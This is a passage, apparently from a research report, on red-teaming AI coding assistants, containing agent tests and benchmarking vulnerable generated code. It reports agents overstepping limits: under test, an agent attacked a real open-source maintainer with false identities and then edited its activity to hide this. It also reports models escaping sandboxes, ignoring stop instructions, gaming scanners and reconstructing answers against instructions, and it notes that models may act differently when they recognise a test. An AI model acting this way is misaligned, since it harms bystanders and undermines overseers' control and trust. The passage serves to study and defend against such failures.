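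The vulnerable-code label has a different weakness, because nobody attacked the programs to see whether the flaws were exploitable. CodeGuru's most frequent finding in the third tournament was the resource leak, in which a program fails to release something it has finished with, such as an open file. It came up 1,221 times, compared with 1,180 for command injection, a flaw that can let an outsider run commands on the machine. Command injection is much more serious, but either flaw could win a conversation. Scanners also miss real flaws and flag safe code, as the next section explains.

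Some defenders also used CodeGuru in training. The Carnegie Mellon team, for example, rewarded its code-repairing model partly for passing CodeGuru's checks. This teaches a model to write code that passes those checks, which may still be insecure. To find out how much of the improvement was real, the organisers would have needed a second scanner that no team had trained on, or actual attacks on the programs.

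Technical problems also affected scores. In the last tournament, the third-placed assistant had 119 conversations listed as "failures", apparently because its software broke down, and the contest counted them as losses. In its other 881 conversations, it held off 85.1% of attacks, almost the same as the winner's 85.4%.

#### How much depends on the attacker

The second-placed assistant in the third tournament stopped 82.9% of attacks on average, but its results varied widely between attackers. The five attacking teams succeeded in 65.5%, 18%, 1%, 1% and 0% of their conversations with it. An organisation that had hired only the last team would have seen no failures in 200 conversations and, by the rule of three, could have concluded that the failure rate was below about 1.5%. That limit would have been correct for that team's attacks but far too low for the best team's.

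Sahai and colleagues conclude that the assistants became consistently safer, because defenders trained on the attacks from each tournament before the next. This is fair for attacks similar to those the defenders had already seen. The assistants improved against most opponents, but the strongest opponent improved more. The best attacker in the third tournament won 58.7% of its conversations, compared with 44.2% for the best attacker in the first.

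The rankings also changed a lot from one tournament to the next. The organisers think this is because successful attacks gave defenders training material, so the attackers did worse the next time. Teams therefore had a reason to hold back their best attacks, which a deployer wants a red team to reveal. The organisers suggest holding tournaments more often or running a continuous contest, with rankings based on an average over time.

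Attackers did better when a conversation developed over several turns than when they made a malicious request at once, so a test made up of single prompts will miss some failures. Four attackers and four defenders took part in the final, where eight expert judges, working in pairs, also red-teamed the assistants by hand and reviewed a sample of the automated attacks for novelty. Purdue won among the attackers, and the University of Illinois won among the defenders with a system based on PurpCode, a method that trains a model to reason about safety before it answers.

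Amazon's second challenge focused on software agents. Agents are harder to test safely than the assistants in the first challenge because their failures can include actions they have already taken, while the assistants' failures were only text in a log.

### When the test does the damage

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. It found that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations, as its *Incident Report* describes.

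To measure how well agents could attack computer systems, AISI asked each one to find a protected piece of data inside a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found 19 actions that went beyond the task. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

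The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people use. The agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. It then used several false identities it had created to press the project's maintainer, a real person with no connection to the test, to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance.

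The agents did all of this without breaking out of the sandbox, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out the most the models could do. Both choices were common in such tests. The public cannot use the models in this configuration, so the incident is weak evidence about what an ordinary coding agent will do in a company's code, but much better evidence about the dangers of testing.

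In some runs, mistakes in the task instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push agents towards out-of-bounds solutions, but does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the rest of the internet or to leave real people alone, because it had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

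The incident also damaged the measurements. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining to other agents on the same challenge how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. This broke the independence between runs that the usual statistics require. Poor containment can therefore make a test's results wrong even when nobody is harmed.

#### Replaying the incident

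During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its human targets as simulated characters. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the malicious change and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They let the model continue from there in a simulation, with another program inventing the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

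After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 added facts. Five of the other six models compared also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. This matters to red teams because asking a model what it would do takes much less work than setting up a task and watching. For example, a coding agent could correctly answer that it shouldn't delete certain files and still delete them halfway through a long job.

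The researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the instruction did not always work. That concern is fair, but the instruction also stopped most of the attacks that 16 relevant facts had failed to stop. They add that testers would normally put such a limit in the original instructions rather than in a summary.

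#### Simulated tests and their price

To see how common the behaviour was, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates another's environment, so that no action reaches the outside world. Each scenario gave the model a security challenge with a stated target and a record of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for the other four models were 1% or less.

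The low rates have different explanations. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its reasoning shows that it mostly held back because of practical difficulties, so it might deliver some where an attack is easier. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also never delivered any, and mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. But Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

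High rates are also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fake, and the model might behave differently if it took them to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model describes everything as fake. That seems right, since Mythos 5 had described a real maintainer as fake.

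Using real services in a test makes the model less likely to notice that it is being tested, but the test can then do real damage. For the most dangerous behaviour, simulation is still the better place to start, because it can't hurt anyone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested the model this way before its public release and found this behaviour without putting bystanders at risk.

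### Containing a test

Other tests went wrong in 2026 for different reasons. Anthropic found four cases in which its models reached the open internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The table below matches each kind of failure with measures from AISI and from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out the practices Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow.

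| What went wrong | What testers can do |
|---|---|
| Testers allowed internet access by default | Block the network, and require a reason for every exception |
| A mistake in the settings left the internet open | Check that the sandbox is sealed before every test |
| Models broke out of a sealed sandbox | Look for weaknesses in advance, by having the model try to escape under close supervision |
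| The agent could not solve the task as intended | Confirm that a legitimate solution exists |
| Nobody told the agent what was off limits | State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in the prompt |
| Testers noticed only afterwards | Run a monitor that can stop the test while it is under way |

Anthropic recommends running the supervised escape attempt without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the sandbox needs only one outside connection, to the model itself. Testers should keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them.

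Anthropic also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If a statement of fact turns out to be false, the model has a reason to doubt everything else it sees. Anthropic thinks that in its own incidents, the false assurance about internet access may have led the model to question whether the systems it reached were real. An instruction stays valid whether or not the sandbox works. But the replays of the AISI incident showed that a model may ignore an instruction, so a written limit can't replace a closed network.

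Monitors can also fail. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring system, which reviewed records after the event, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of Anthropic's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor should therefore have its own description of what the test allows, and check the agent's actions and network traffic against it. It also has to work fast. The actions AISI discovered on 28 July had begun on 25 July, and general security monitoring picked them up, since the test itself was not being monitored.

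These measures slow testing and make it somewhat less realistic. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and had resumed most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agent without internet access can't install packages from a public site, which is an ordinary part of programming and a common way for malicious code to get in. Testers can restore some of this realism by providing a local copy of the package site or by allowing connections only to a few named addresses.

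Anthropic does not ask customers to follow these practices when they use its models with the normal safeguards on. A deployer that red-teams its own coding agent should still adopt the easier ones, because its red team will be trying to make the agent misbehave. A test of whether hidden text in a file can make the agent delete a database or send out a password should use a copy of the database and a fake password. The agent should also have no working credentials for live systems and no way to publish code or send messages to strangers. The red team can then let an attack run to the end to see what it would have done, which would be irresponsible on the real system.

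## How fixed adversarial test sets work

When a red team finds a way to make a model fail, researchers can turn the failure into a task and give it to every later model. They also write tasks from scratch or take them from real software projects. A fixed test set consists of scenarios, prompts, sampling settings, an oracle and a score.

BaxBench, which appeared in 2025, tests whether models can write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles visitors' requests. It combines 28 scenarios, each describing what one application must do, with 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks. Testers can leave security out of the prompt, add a general reminder about it, or list the weaknesses the tests will look for. The oracle starts the finished program in an isolated container, checks that it works and then attacks it. The score is the share of tasks in which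 the program passes every functional test and no attack succeeds.

Sampling settings determine how many answers the tester takes and how much randomness the model uses. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) took three answers per task from ordinary models and averaged the results, but took only one from the more expensive reasoning models. For agents, the settings also include the surrounding software. Wu and colleagues allowed each agent up to 500 turns and cut off its network access so that it couldn't search for answers.

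Changing any of these parts can change the score. Claude Opus 4.5's published success rate on BaxBench is 56% with the plain prompt and 69% with the list of weaknesses (Farinha, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, 2026). The score also depends on how many attempts are counted. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's agent Claude Code attempted each of 48 tasks in five sessions, with a prompt that asked for secure code. It produced working, secure code in 87.9% of attempts, and at least once in five attempts on 91.7% of tasks. The higher figure is little use to a programmer who can't tell which of the five programs is secure.

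### What test sets ask models to do

#### Ordinary requests

BaxBench tasks require whole applications, while tasks in SusVibes, another 2025 set, require coding agents to add features to existing projects. To build the 186 SusVibes tasks, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found changes in public repositories that had repaired a security flaw, went back to the version before the repair, and removed the whole feature that contained the flaw. The agent has to write the missing feature from a description that doesn't mention security. The projects average 236,000 lines of code.

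The oracle uses the project's own tests. The old, flawed version must pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both. This is a good check that the security tests detect the flaw. But each task averages only 3.5 security tests, all aimed at one past flaw, so an agent could avoid that flaw, introduce a different one and still pass.

#### Misleading context

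Other tests keep the task the same but change the text around it. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, had GPT-4o rewrite the comments in code that a model had to complete. One version changed advice to check the input into advice to switch the checks off, and another changed an instruction into a beginner's informal question. They tried both on SafeCoder, a method that trains models on examples of secure code. The share of the generated code that a scanner classified as secure fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with the reversed advice, and to 86.3% with the informal question.

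The first drop is hard to interpret because a model that omits a check is following an instruction given in a comment. The drop on the informal question is a real weakness because the requested program is the same, but it is only 2.7 points.

#### Malicious requests

Meta's CyberSecEval (2023) tests whether models write vulnerable code and whether they help with cyberattacks. According to *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025), it scores the code with static analysis. To test for help with cyberattacks, it prompts models for help with tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. One language model spells out the implications of each answer, and another judges whether they are harmful. RMCBench (2024) focuses on malicious code. It prompts models to write a malicious program from a description, or to complete or translate an existing one, and counts how often they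 refuse.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues wrote a set of 509 requests about malware, copyright violations and other harmful uses of code. They sorted each response into one of four categories: a refusal, a refusal with some harmless information, an answer with a warning, and full compliance. People labelled a sample of responses, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels to score the rest. Having a separate category for answers with warnings is useful because a simple search for cautious language could mistake them for refusals. But the researchers discarded requests that could also have a legitimate purpose, so the set can't measure how often a model refuses legitimate security work.

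#### Risky actions

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests what agents do as well as what they write. One part has 4,050 cases in which a user asks an agent to carry out a risky operation, such as deleting a sensitive system file. The request may contain the code to run or describe the operation in ordinary language. A script then inspects the sandbox, for example by listing the folder to see whether the file is still there, and records whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

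The other part contains 160 requests for malware, covering eight malware families. Language models and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, assess the results.

RedCode's original scores are out of date because the 19 agents it tested ran on models such as GPT-4. Those agents refused risky operations less often when the request was in ordinary language than when it was in code. Agents with stronger models refused more of the risky operations but also wrote more effective malware. Some of the same researchers later built RedCodeAgent.

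In RedCode, the user asks for the risky operations, and a user may have every right to delete a file. The set therefore measures whether an agent questions a dangerous request, not how often it destroys files by accident, as Claude Code allegedly did.

### How oracles go wrong

| Oracle | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Code scanner | Safe code in a form the scanner doesn't recognise | A flaw outside its patterns, or one it loses track of |
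| Executed exploit | An attack that "succeeds" against acceptable behaviour | A flaw that none of the attacks targets |
| Judging model | Sound work that the model rejects | A flaw that the model overlooks or excuses |
| Human expert | Code that fails one expert's standard but not another's | A subtle flaw in a long program |

Scanners often give different results for the same program. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes a program that unpacks data from a visitor in a way that lets an attacker run commands. The scanner CodeQL missed the flaw because it failed to track the data through the error-handling code. Another scanner, Bandit, flagged the program, as did GPT-4o.

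Attacks on the running program can also miss many vulnerabilities. Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests and attacks for BaxBench's scenarios. Their system keeps an attack only if it succeeds against a vulnerable version of a program and fails against a repaired version. The new attacks marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the original attacks, which security experts had written. The researchers checked all 71 new security tests by hand and found only one unsound. BaxBench's original scores therefore made models look more secure than they were.

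Among 2,227 working programs, the new attacks also missed 164 that the original tests had marked insecure, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. In both versions, attacks that tried to exhaust a program's memory or processing time were often spurious, so von Arx and colleagues left them out of their main results.

Judging models can be very poor oracles. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers of work known to be correct or wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong work but rejected 58.4% of the correct work. Models may do better or worse at spotting security flaws, so testers should first try a judging model on programs whose flaws are known.

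Human experts are the usual standard for checking the other oracles, but they sometimes disagree or make mistakes. Von Arx and colleagues found low agreement between reviewers on whether a set of attacks was thorough enough. They also found that two of the functional tests written by BaxBench's experts were incorrect.

### Correcting a measured rate

If a tester knows how often an oracle errs, it is possible to correct the measured rate. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are flawed. A scanner flags 80% of the flawed programs and 5% of the sound ones. The measured rate is:

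0.80 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.24 + 0.035 = 27.5%

To recover the true rate, subtract the share of sound programs that the scanner flags, then divide by the difference between its two flagging rates:

true rate = (measured rate − share of sound programs flagged) / (share of flawed programs flagged − share of sound programs flagged)

(0.275 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.225 / 0.75 = 30%

The measured rate is close to the true one only because the scanner's errors partly cancel out. For every 100 programs, the scanner misses six flawed ones and wrongly flags 3.5 sound ones on average. If the model improves until only 10% of its programs are flawed, the measured rate is 12.5%, which is now too high, and the 20-point improvement is measured as 15 points.

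The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 200 programs, the measured 27.5% has a margin of error of about six points, and the corrected 30% has a margin of about eight. The second margin assumes that the scanner's error rates are known exactly, which they never are. If the scanner catches only 60% of flawed programs, the measured 27.5% implies a true rate of 41%. Error rates measured on one model's code may also be wrong for another's, so the tester should have experts check a sample of the code under test and estimate the rates from that.

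Some oracles distinguish correct from wrong work too poorly for their measured failure rates to be corrected. In the reviewing test above, GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of wrong work and 58.4% of correct work. Its measured failure rate would therefore rise only from 58.4% to 59.6% as the true failure rate rose from 0% to 100%.

### Why secure code also has to work

A model can score well on a test that measures only security even if its code doesn't work. The symposium paper by Tessa and colleagues cites SVEN, an early method for steering models towards secure code, which scored 71.91% for security. The score fell to 29.14% when another group counted only code that also worked.

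The paper examines five methods of making generated code more secure and argues that their reported gains are fragile for five reasons:

- Researchers mostly test with cooperative, well-formed prompts.
- They measure security and function on separate tasks.
- They rely on scanners as oracles.
- Each method comes with its own tests, so a score of 80% for one can't be compared with 80% for another.
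- The field shares wider problems with language-model research, such as leaked test data and conclusions drawn from small models.

These objections are sound, but the symposium paper is a position paper with two small examples, one of which is SafeCoder's drop of 2.7 points. Most of the evidence comes from the larger audit in which the same group rewrote comments. That audit covers PromSec, which repairs code and rewrites the prompt until a scanner reports no flaws. CodeQL classified 98.5% of PromSec's output as secure, but 60% of the output didn't run, and only 13.3% passed unit tests that covered both function and security. When Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in the prompts, the share CodeQL classified as secure rose to 99.4%, while the share that passed the unit tests fell to 3.1%.

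The audit's main finding, that scanners overestimate security by 7 to 21 times, is less convincing. It compares scanner verdicts, which cover only security, with tests of both security and function, so much of the gap may come from broken code rather than missed flaws. The audit also reports that only 3.0% of SafeCoder's output passed the unit tests but 10.2% passed those tests and every other oracle, which is impossible. The models it tested were also old and small. The audit is good evidence that broken code can score well on security scanners, but its exact figures should not be applied to current models.

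A combined score can also be unfair to secure programs, because functional tests sometimes fail them for being strict. Farinha, who works for a security firm, gave models requirements from his own security manual before they wrote code. In a BaxBench run with Claude Opus 4.5, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of programs that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. Some of the stricter programs failed functional tests because they required longer passwords than the tests supplied, or would not start with the test's 11-character secret key.

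Farinha worked out these explanations after seeing the results, and each condition had only 28 tasks. The example still shows why testers should publish the functional score, the combined score and the share of working programs that are secure. That share can rise because the code is safer, or because the harder programs no longer work and so are no longer counted.

### Current rates of vulnerable code

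The most widely publicised figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and repair. According to its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), models pass its security test 56% of the time on average, about the same as a year earlier. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68%. Reasoning models passed 56%, compared with 51% for other models, but models specialised for coding had no advantage.

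Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test with 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. The model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own scanner looks for the flaw.

Pass rates vary widely by flaw, so a different mix of flaws would produce a very different average. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* gives pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for weak cryptography. The rate is only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in other visitors' browsers, and 12% for log injection, in which an attacker writes false entries into a program's records. These four rates average 49%, compared with the published overall average of 56%, possibly because the figures cover different sets of models.

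Veracode has a commercial interest in low pass rates, and its scanner has the same kinds of blind spots as other scanners. The company contrasts insecure code with "code that works", but it only describes checking that the code is syntactically correct. It also tests models on their own, without the software that lets an agent run and revise its work.

However, models do no better on academic tests that require working code. Von Arx and colleagues used their system to build AutoBaxBench, a successor to BaxBench with 40 new scenarios. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working programs for 83% of tasks, but working and secure ones for only 36%. On the ten hardest scenarios, the score for working and secure programs was 25%.

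Newer systems still vary enormously from one test to another:

| Test | System | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| BaxBench's 28 scenarios in the Flask framework, run by Farinha | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 86% | 64% |
| Agent Security League, based on SusVibes | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |

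The last row comes from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by another security company. The score in that row was the highest for security among 21 combinations of agent and model in mid-2026. When Zhao and colleagues introduced SusVibes in 2025, the best-performing agent wrote working code for 57% of tasks and secure code for 11.8%. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, running in the agent OpenCode, passed the functional tests on 93% of SusVibes tasks and the security tests on 28%.

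SusVibes scores are low partly because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had originally written with a security flaw. The original programmers would therefore score zero. A score of 24% means that agents still make most of the mistakes that people made in the same places, not that 76% of AI-written code is insecure. The best result in Wu and colleagues' test was similarly low, at 25.1%.

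Across these tests, agents write working code far more reliably than secure code, and the gap is widest in large existing projects. No single percentage describes how often current models write vulnerable code, so a test is most useful to a deployer when its languages, project sizes and types of flaw match those in the deployer's own work.

### What a fixed set misses

A fixed test set can't contain attacks invented after it was written, such as those CAISI's red team designed for its hijacking tests. Developers can also train a model on the published attacks, which improves its score without necessarily making it resist other attacks.

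SusVibes takes its tasks from public repositories, so a model may also have seen the correct repair in its training data. *Recall Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Endor Labs at first saw strong results from several new models, especially Claude Opus 4.8. It then found that some scores were inflated, partly because agents had recalled the published repairs or found traces of them in the files they were given. According to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*, some agents had also reconstructed the repair from a project's version history, even though their instructions forbade it. The company added a check for such cheating.

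One remedy is to keep writing new tasks. AutoBaxBuilder, a system by von Arx and colleagues, produces a scenario in about two hours for less than $4. A person then needs about 15 minutes to verify it, compared with three hours to write one by hand. To check whether models have an advantage on tests they helped write, the researchers built a second set of 40 scenarios with different models. The rankings were almost the same, and the researchers found no systematic advantage.

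Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60% on BaxBench but only 36% on AutoBaxBench. AutoBaxBench's more thorough attacks are a more likely explanation for the drop than memorisation of the older test. Even on the easiest new scenarios, which are simpler on average than BaxBench's, the model scored only 36%, although it wrote working programs just as often as on BaxBench.

Most fixed sets also miss problems that arise over long sessions, because they give the model one request and score the result. In practice, a programmer may work with an agent for days, changing the requirements and returning to old code. The agent may write a correct permission check on the first day, then remove it on the third while fixing something else. Fixed sets can include scripted conversations, but the scripted messages stay the same whatever the model does.

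Finally, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, a possibility that Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out in their simulations. A short, tidy task with an obvious opportunity for SQL injection looks like a test, and a model that recognises it as one might take more care than it would with the same query in a large, untidy project.

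## How deployers can check generated code

A deployer usually can't retrain the model it uses, but it can choose which model writes its code and check each change before anyone relies on it. Most of these checks are older than AI coding, but they matter more now because models produce so much code and people read less of it.

### Choosing and testing a model

Public rankings of coding models are a limited guide to how secure their code is. Zhao and colleagues compared four models from 2025 on the SusVibes tasks that all four had solved. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for the most tasks overall, but only 18.3% of its solutions to the shared tasks were secure, compared with 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the fewest tasks overall. The average also varied with the agent software around the model, from 17.4% for Claude Code to 23.3% for SWE-agent. Deployers should therefore test a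 model inside the agent they plan to use.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) found across thirteen current models that stronger models tend to write more secure code. However, the leading agents in that comparison still wrote working but insecure code for about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

The security of generated code can depend as much on the deployer's existing code as on the model. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested five current agents on filling in missing pieces of real C and C++ projects. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's code compiled and withstood a known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across the five agents.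 A company with security flaws in its existing code will probably get less secure code than a public test suggests.

A deployer can get a more relevant result by applying the SusVibes method to its own projects, turning each old security fix into a task. The model is unlikely to have seen a private project in training, so memorised answers are less of a problem.

This takes staff time to set up and covers only the kinds of flaw the company has already found. Small tests also can't show which of two similar models writes more secure code. If one model writes secure code for 25 of 100 tasks and another for 35 of 100 different tasks, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows the margin.

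### Security instructions

Asking for secure code takes very little effort. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex descriptions of 100 web applications, each with and without an extra paragraph on security. The paragraph asked for parameterised queries, strong password storage, protected session cookies and several other measures. It followed advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a list of the most serious web security risks. Scanners examined all 400 resulting applications.

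The scanners reported about 20 findings per application without the paragraph and 13 or 14 with it. Most of the improvement came from simple settings, such as security headers, which control what a page may do in a visitor's browser. Serious findings in the code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54.

However, the agents relied on about twice as many outside packages, and serious warnings about known flaws in those packages rose from 198 to 344. The agents had treated the paragraph partly as a list of features to build. Among 38 pairs of applications that didn't need user accounts, 36 included login or session packages with the paragraph, compared with 17 without it. Three packages accounted for all the serious warnings that came only from newly added packages. The twelve applications in which agents chose equivalent packages instead had no serious warnings. Andročec therefore suggests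 naming suitable libraries in the instructions, which is easy to do, though twelve applications is a small sample.

Andročec checked that the applications started, but not that their features worked. Zhao and colleagues did run functional tests when they tried stronger instructions on Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder about security | 57.0% | 11.8% |
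| Agent first lists the flaws it might introduce | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Instruction names the flaw that the task tests for | 55.4% | 15.1% |

When the agent listed possible flaws, it produced five more secure solutions but 13 fewer working ones across 186 tasks. That may still be a good trade, since somebody will notice a broken feature but may never notice a security flaw. Naming the flaw for the agent led to six more secure solutions and only three fewer working ones, but a deployer rarely knows in advance which flaw to name.

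*Broken by Default* (2026) reports that asking five older models for secure code reduced the average rate of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and that memory-allocation flaws remained about as common.

Newer agents respond better to security instructions. Sun and colleagues found that one sentence about following good security practice substantially raised the share of web applications that passed both functional and security tests. In the C and C++ tasks, the same sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 91% to 100% when similar existing code was secure, and from 42% to 68% when it was insecure. Telling the agents to follow the project's existing style, a common instruction, made them copy more flaws.

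It also helps to ask the agent for a review afterwards. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. Without being asked, the five agents rarely mentioned it in their final messages, and the best did so only 11.8% of the time. The researchers asked only about flawed code, so the results don't show how often an agent would wrongly report a flaw in sound code. That could happen often, since GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half of the correct work in the reviewing test described earlier.

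### Scanning in the editor and before merging

A scanner in the editor can warn about a flaw while the programmer or agent is still working on the code. A second scan, before a change is merged into the shared code, also covers people who have switched off the editor scanner.

GitHub announced a check of this kind for Copilot in February 2023. An AI-based filter was to block suggestions with hard-coded passwords, SQL injection or path injection, in which a visitor's text leads the program to a file outside the intended folder. Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, then repeated the Python part of an earlier test. The share of vulnerable suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, but the results varied a lot by flaw:

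| Flaw | Target of the filter | Vulnerable before | Vulnerable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded passwords | Yes | 13 of 66 | 0 of 47 |
| Path injection | Yes | 12 of 30 | 3 of 25 |
| SQL injection | Yes | 33 of 57 | 23 of 52 |
| Poorly protected passwords | No | 40 of 61 | 3 of 46 |
| Unsafe loading of data from visitors | No | 20 of 68 | 35 of 57 |

The filter probably helped, but the largest improvement was in a flaw that GitHub had not listed among its targets. Copilot had changed in other ways between the tests, and so had the version of CodeQL, the scanner used to check most of the suggestions. The figures are now only of historical interest. More recent measurements, such as Andročec's of Claude Code and Codex, cover the whole product, so they can't show what a built-in filter contributes.

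A clean scan is weak evidence of safety if the scanner covers the language poorly. In Andročec's experiment, scanners that read the code reported about seven findings per application in JavaScript and Python, but only 0.6 in PHP. Tools that probed the running applications found about 11 per application in every language, so the PHP code was probably no safer. The PHP scanner produced four findings across 60 applications, and no tool checked the PHP packages for known flaws. A deployer can find such gaps by planting a few known flaws and seeing whether the scanner reports them.

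The main drawback of scanning is the time people spend on false positives. Andročec set aside 832 of 7,553 findings as likely false positives and did not confirm that any of the rest were exploitable.

### Repair loops

A scan-and-repair loop sends the scanner's warnings back to the model, which edits the code until the scanner reports none. This saves programmers a lot of routine work, but the model may learn only how to pass the scan.

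In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-Nano, a small model, revise 24 short programs through ten rounds with four kinds of request, for 96 runs in total. In one version, a scanner rejected any revision that introduced new vulnerabilities it could detect. No run ended with more serious scanner findings than it had started with. But a second model, which reviewed the code for problems that scanners miss, found more of them at the end than at the start in 20 of the 96 runs, compared with 12 without the scanner.

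Two of their examples show how code can pass a scan and still become less secure. In one, the model was asked to simplify a program and deleted the function that checked visitors' input. The database queries were still parameterised, so the scanner reported nothing. In the other, the model was asked to add a shortcut for administrators and created a route that skipped the permission check. Scanners mostly look for dangerous patterns, so they often miss the removal of a safeguard.

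Chen and colleagues argue that scanning made these hidden losses more common, perhaps because passing the scan encouraged larger changes. But the difference between 12 and 20 runs could easily be chance, and it rests on a single model's judgement. Their own system also protects a list of security-critical functions and patterns from deletion. It reduced runs with hidden losses to two, but completed only about 77% of the tasks.

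Kadam compared a repair loop with the simpler method of generating several answers and keeping the one that scores best. With the same number of model calls, the loop did better only on the counts from its own code analyser. A judging model rated the loop's code lower than the simpler method's for all four models tested.

Repair loops work better on small problems. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the clearest gains when the warning was specific and the repair stayed within one file. Repairs across a whole project often had side effects that later rounds had to address. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) examined loops that repair infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks. Some repairs caused security checks that had passed before to fail, although most apparent cases were measurement errors. Stopping after the third round worked best.

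A deployer that uses a repair loop should limit the number of rounds and rerun the functional tests after each one. It should also keep a second scanner outside the loop and never pass that scanner's warnings to the model.

### Secrets and invented packages

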